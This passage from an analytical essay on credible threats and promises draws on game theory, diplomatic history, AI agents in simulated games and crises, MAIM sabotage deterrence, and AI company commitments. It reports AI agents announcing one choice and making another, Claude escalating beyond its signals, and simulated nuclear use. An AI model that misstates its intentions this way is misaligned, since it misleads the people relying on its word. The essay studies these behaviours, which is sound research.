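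In mixed groups, the problem was instead unequal earnings. A single Llama agent announcing first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round in the diner's dilemma, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models interpreting announcements differently. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, as if their announcements were commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gaps lasted all ten rounds, but they were much smaller in the other games.

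GPT-5.2 and Claude became more honest with each other but did not cooperate. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their earnings stayed at 2.00 because, although they had learned to believe each other's announcements, neither was promising anything the other wanted.

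This is closer to promising than the one-round study was, because the agents chose their own words and had a reputation to protect. But an announcement such as "I'll order the cheap dish" did not depend on what the others did, and only reputation enforced it.

### Threats in simulated crises

The most relevant evidence on threats comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model signalled what it intended to do and separately chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

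Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their signals with their actions 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini 50 per cent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's signals and actions matched 84 per cent of the time, but it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. An opponent would have done well to treat Claude's signals as the least it might do, but Payne found that opponents failed to adapt.

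These rates compare what a model said it would do on a turn with what it did on that turn. They do not measure how often models carried out threats, because a threat is conditional on the opponent not complying. Both sides moved at the same time, and the opponent saw each signal only on the next turn, so the signal could not affect the opponent's move on the turn it was about.

Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of those that reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons. These figures too measure responses to actions, from nuclear alerts to actual strikes, rather than to verbal threats. Opponents had a reason to stand firm, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The low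 rate of backing down may reflect the scoring as much as the models' response to threats.

GPT-5.2 showed how a reputation for restraint can backfire. In games without a deadline, it signalled and practised restraint, and opponents who believed its signals escalated. It lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes by escalating sharply near the end against opponents who expected it to hold back. This resembles Schelling's point that a reputation binds someone only while it will matter later. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

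A more recent experiment, in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), tested whether talk reduces conflict. Pairs of agents, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, decided in each period whether to attack or do nothing. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but both did better under mutual peace than mutual attack. Without messages, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5 per cent when agents could send public, non-binding messages.

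In both versions, nearly all of the attacks came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The reduction must therefore come mostly from agents who held back before any message could reassure them, perhaps because they expected to be able to talk. The messages could also contain either promises or threats, so we cannot tell from the overall difference which of the two helped.

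None of these studies compares threats and promises made by the same AI agents in the same position. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's crises and the ten-round games, but we cannot compare the signals it matched with actions in the crises to the announcements it broke in the games. In the crises it faced a single rival under rules that rewarded escalation, while in the diner's dilemma it played in a group of five and gained by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others did.

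A fair test would give an agent the same partner and the same stakes, make it sacrifice the same amount to keep its word, and vary only whether it offered a reward or threatened a punishment. The test would also need many cases in which the partner defied a threat and many in which the partner accepted a promise, because the agent has to decide whether to keep its word only in those cases.

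## What the record of states and AI companies shows

Governments have far more at stake than students in a laboratory when they make threats, but they too have to convince the other side that complying will bring safety. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if he also believes "And if you stop I won't." Immunity gave the spy in the payoff table the same assurance.

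A guard who only wants an intruder to stay where he is can show him that staying there is safe by leaving him alone while he does. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, and with these it is harder to assure the other side that complying is safe. If an army demands that its enemy retreat a mile, the enemy can't be sure the army won't then demand a second mile. Schelling notes that even libraries have to offer forgiveness when they campaign to get their books back.

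Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the difference between the chance of suffering it after a provocation and the chance of suffering it without one. Suppose a government thinks it faces a 90 per cent chance of attack if it defies a demand and a 60 per cent chance if it complies. Only the 30-point difference gives it a reason to comply. The threatener could widen that difference by 10 points by raising the first figure to 100 per cent, or by 40 points by lowering the second to 20 per cent.

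Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble convincing others that they will fight, and powerful ones to have more trouble convincing others that they will hold back. Voters make this worse, because they tend to see the value of resolve more readily than the value of restraint.

### A test of assurances

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested these ideas with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to harass American forces in the area if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or later demanded more.

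| | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier bargain | about 0 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and it did not make China's threat any less believable. Military strength made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as Myerson would expect. The effect on the threat was larger in this scenario, so strength still helped China on balance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for strength to make it more believable. If a threat is already believable, extra strength may do little more than weaken the assurance.

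The respondents were ordinary citizens advising on a hypothetical crisis, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. The direction of the effects is better evidence, because random assignment rules out many of the other explanations that complicate historical cases.

### Assurances in practice

American threats have a poor record of success, despite the country's power. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites counts that put their success rate at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on the method. He blames an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the target doubt that it will escape punishment by complying.

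In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its programme to build weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, although it never fully disclosed what it had done. Its leaders gradually concluded that the sanctions would stay whatever they did. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance.

Libya shows how much effort an assurance can take. Muammar Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 deepened his suspicion. The two governments privately showed him what they already knew about his nuclear purchases, so that he would not fear giving them grounds for further demands. He gave up the programme that year. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple him. Despite this precedent, Iran accepted limits on its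 own nuclear programme in 2015, which Pauly attributes partly to American efforts to separate the nuclear demands from other disputes.

### Munich, 1938

A target can also believe an assurance too readily. In *Modeling threats and promises* (2022), Zagare and Kilgour study the Munich crisis with a game in which one state decides whether to make a demand and the target decides whether to comply. The first state can then keep or break its promise if the target complies, and fight or back down if the target resists. Neither state is certain of the other's preferences.

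In September 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He threatened to take it by force and promised that it would be his last territorial claim. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed the promise and agreed to give him the areas with a German majority. When Chamberlain returned a week later to settle the details, Hitler also demanded immediate military occupation. Britain mobilised its navy, and France and Czechoslovakia mobilised too. Hitler then backed down and accepted a conference at Munich, which gave him the Sudetenland. Within six months he had taken most of what was left of the country.

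Zagare and Kilgour argue that Hitler pressed his demands because he thought Britain and France would give way. Once they mobilised, he had to seem likely to keep a promise and reluctant to fight, because a determined opponent would not settle with him otherwise. In 1939 he again raised his demands at the last moment, this time over Poland, but Britain could not convince him that it would fight.

The model makes sense of the sudden reversal, but it isn't a strong test of the theory, because it has ten equilibria and Zagare and Kilgour chose some of its assumptions to fit what they knew about the crisis. They also concede that nobody can tell whether Hitler preferred a settlement all along, changed his mind or was pretending. In the model, he is "honourable" at Munich. That label fits only if the promise in question was that he would not seize the Sudetenland by force that autumn, because he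 broke the larger promise that Chamberlain cared about.

### Why successes are hard to count

A deterrent threat that works perfectly leaves historians little evidence. Schelling compares such a threat to a tripwire attached to explosives; if it works, "the thing never goes off." Historians may see that nobody crossed a border, but the neighbour may never have wanted to cross it. A kept promise is easier to find because somebody had to do something to keep it.

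The success rates that Pauly cites don't show how likely threats in general are to work. They leave out governments that behave because they foresee a threat, and the governments they do include may be unusually stubborn. Recording a success also requires a judgement about what the target would have done without the threat.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

These difficulties bear on a proposal to manage competition over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from using AI to gain lasting dominance. They expect states to deter such attempts by threatening to sabotage them, and call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

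Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the threat of sabotage is easy to carry out for now because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to bury, most companies' security is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They also stress that a state would sabotage a rival's project whenever it saw the project as an imminent danger, rather than in retaliation.

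By Schelling's test, that makes part of MAIM a warning. A government that would sooner risk a confrontation than live under a rival's superintelligence has its own reason to interfere. This is most plausible for cyberattacks, which intelligence agencies prepare anyway. Firing missiles at a nuclear-armed country is another matter, since almost any government would want to avoid it when the time came. At that end of the scale MAIM is a true threat, with all the usual problems of making people believe it. (Hendrycks and Khoja do not draw this distinction themselves.)

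Critics have focused on where the line would be. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable event. AI progress is more like Schelling's story of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child dips his feet, then stands up, then wades, and each step is only slightly different from the last. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI research that runs without human involvement. They add that a vague line can still deter, since American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. This is a fair point, but a state reluctant to carry out sabotage can also use a vague line as an excuse to wait.

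The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that these threats assume rivals can detect some stage of AI progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and they reply that most projections are for months or years. If Abecassis is right, better-drafted threats won't help.

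Both sides also have to see the same danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a risk that one of them has not heard of it. They accept that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation. Even credible threats may not keep the peace. In Payne's simulated crises, two copies of Claude with highly credible threats reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

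### What a state would gain by stopping

The most serious objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that halts its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one whose programme is sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. In Myerson's terms, the gap between the outcomes of defiance and compliance is too small for the threat to work.

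A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose finishing the project is worth V to a state, and sabotage would wreck the project and impose a further cost C. Stopping is worth A, which depends on the assurances the state receives. If the chance of sabotage is s, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sC on average. The state does better to stop only if

s > (V − A)/(V + C).

If A and C are both zero, as in the RAND objection, no threat of sabotage can make stopping the better choice. If V is 10, C is 2 and A is still zero, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 83 per cent. If the state could also count on its rival stopping, and valued that at 4, a chance just above 50 per cent would do. If it gave that assurance only even odds of holding, the figure would be 67 per cent. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

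Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, it might avoid the most alarming methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would keep racing if it expected the threat to be carried out. Most of this reply supports the claim that threats would slow a race or make it less dangerous, which is easier to defend than the claim that they would prevent one.

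Hendrycks and Khoja also acknowledge that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. But if states can't trust each other that far, a state that stops pursuing superintelligence has little reason to trust a rival's assurance that it has stopped too. They propose inspections, and the threat of sabotage against a state that cheats would enforce its promise to stop.

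*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how a country with very powerful AI might commit itself to respecting other countries' sovereignty. It raises the possibility that if the United States became able to bind itself in this way, adversaries might try to coerce it into making further commitments. The secret ballot protects Schelling's voter from a similar danger, because a voter who can't prove how he voted is harder to coerce.

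### How anyone would know

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether AI development has stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would control both advanced chips and the research that makes AI more capable, on the grounds that neither control would be enough alone. Inspectors from an international body would pay particular attention to organisations with the expertise and resources to break the rules, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement might also have to ban research into training AI across many scattered sites, because such training would make cheating harder to detect.

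*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much monitoring a pause between two leading AI powers would need. Under the paper's assumptions, a pause leaves both better off, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. The faster a country could catch up by cheating, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. In one comparison, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that works when it is signed may need much stronger inspections later if the trailing country keeps adding computing power.

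### What AI companies have promised

Companies have mostly made promises rather than threats. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

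This commitment in OpenAI's charter is a promise in Schelling's sense, and keeping it would take a very large sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to give up the race just when winning looked most valuable. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival was safe enough, close enough and well-intentioned enough, and the charter sets no penalty for judging wrongly. Schelling's advice about checkable terms applies here, because a company that did not want to keep the promise could find a reason to doubt almost any rival.

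The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly dangerous levels of AI. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state.

The October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, and it promised to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate. In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular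 reports on the risks of its models. Its reasons included that tests could not clearly show when a model had become dangerous, that government action had been slow, and that the world might be less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on.

The last reason is serious, and it is the same worry that kept Schelling's two Red Cross donors from paying first. Anthropic also announced the change openly. Even so, little held the company to its promise. It released itself without needing anyone's consent, and the only harm was to its reputation.

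The fullest measurement of whether AI companies keep their promises covers the voluntary commitments that sixteen of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

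A company that scored zero here may still have kept its word, since it may have had good security and said nothing about it. But an outsider deciding whether to rely on a promise can't easily tell a company that keeps it in secret from one that doesn't keep it.

### The proposals of late 2026

By the end of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for something firmer than voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Governments would be able to block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

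In Schelling's terms, which Amodei does not use, this is a request for outside enforcement. It resembles a firm's "right" to be sued, because each company could restrain itself more easily if it knew that the law would restrain its competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape for their own benefit. Sacks could be right about who would benefit and still be wrong that the rules are unnecessary, because a law that makes promises enforceable may also be too expensive for small competitors to follow. *Agreements Have a Clock* discusses another objection, that a government restraining its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign rival. A national law can enforce promises between American companies but not between the United States and China.

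On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Altman and Brockman also stated a preference, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The rest is a proposal, since it does not bind OpenAI if the other companies decline. It would become a set of conditional promises only once companies had agreed on the limits and on what would happen to anyone who broke them.

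They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Perplexity would be a crude stand-in for ability, as sales are for a salesman's effort, so a company could keep to an agreed score and still build a model far more capable than the limit was meant to allow.
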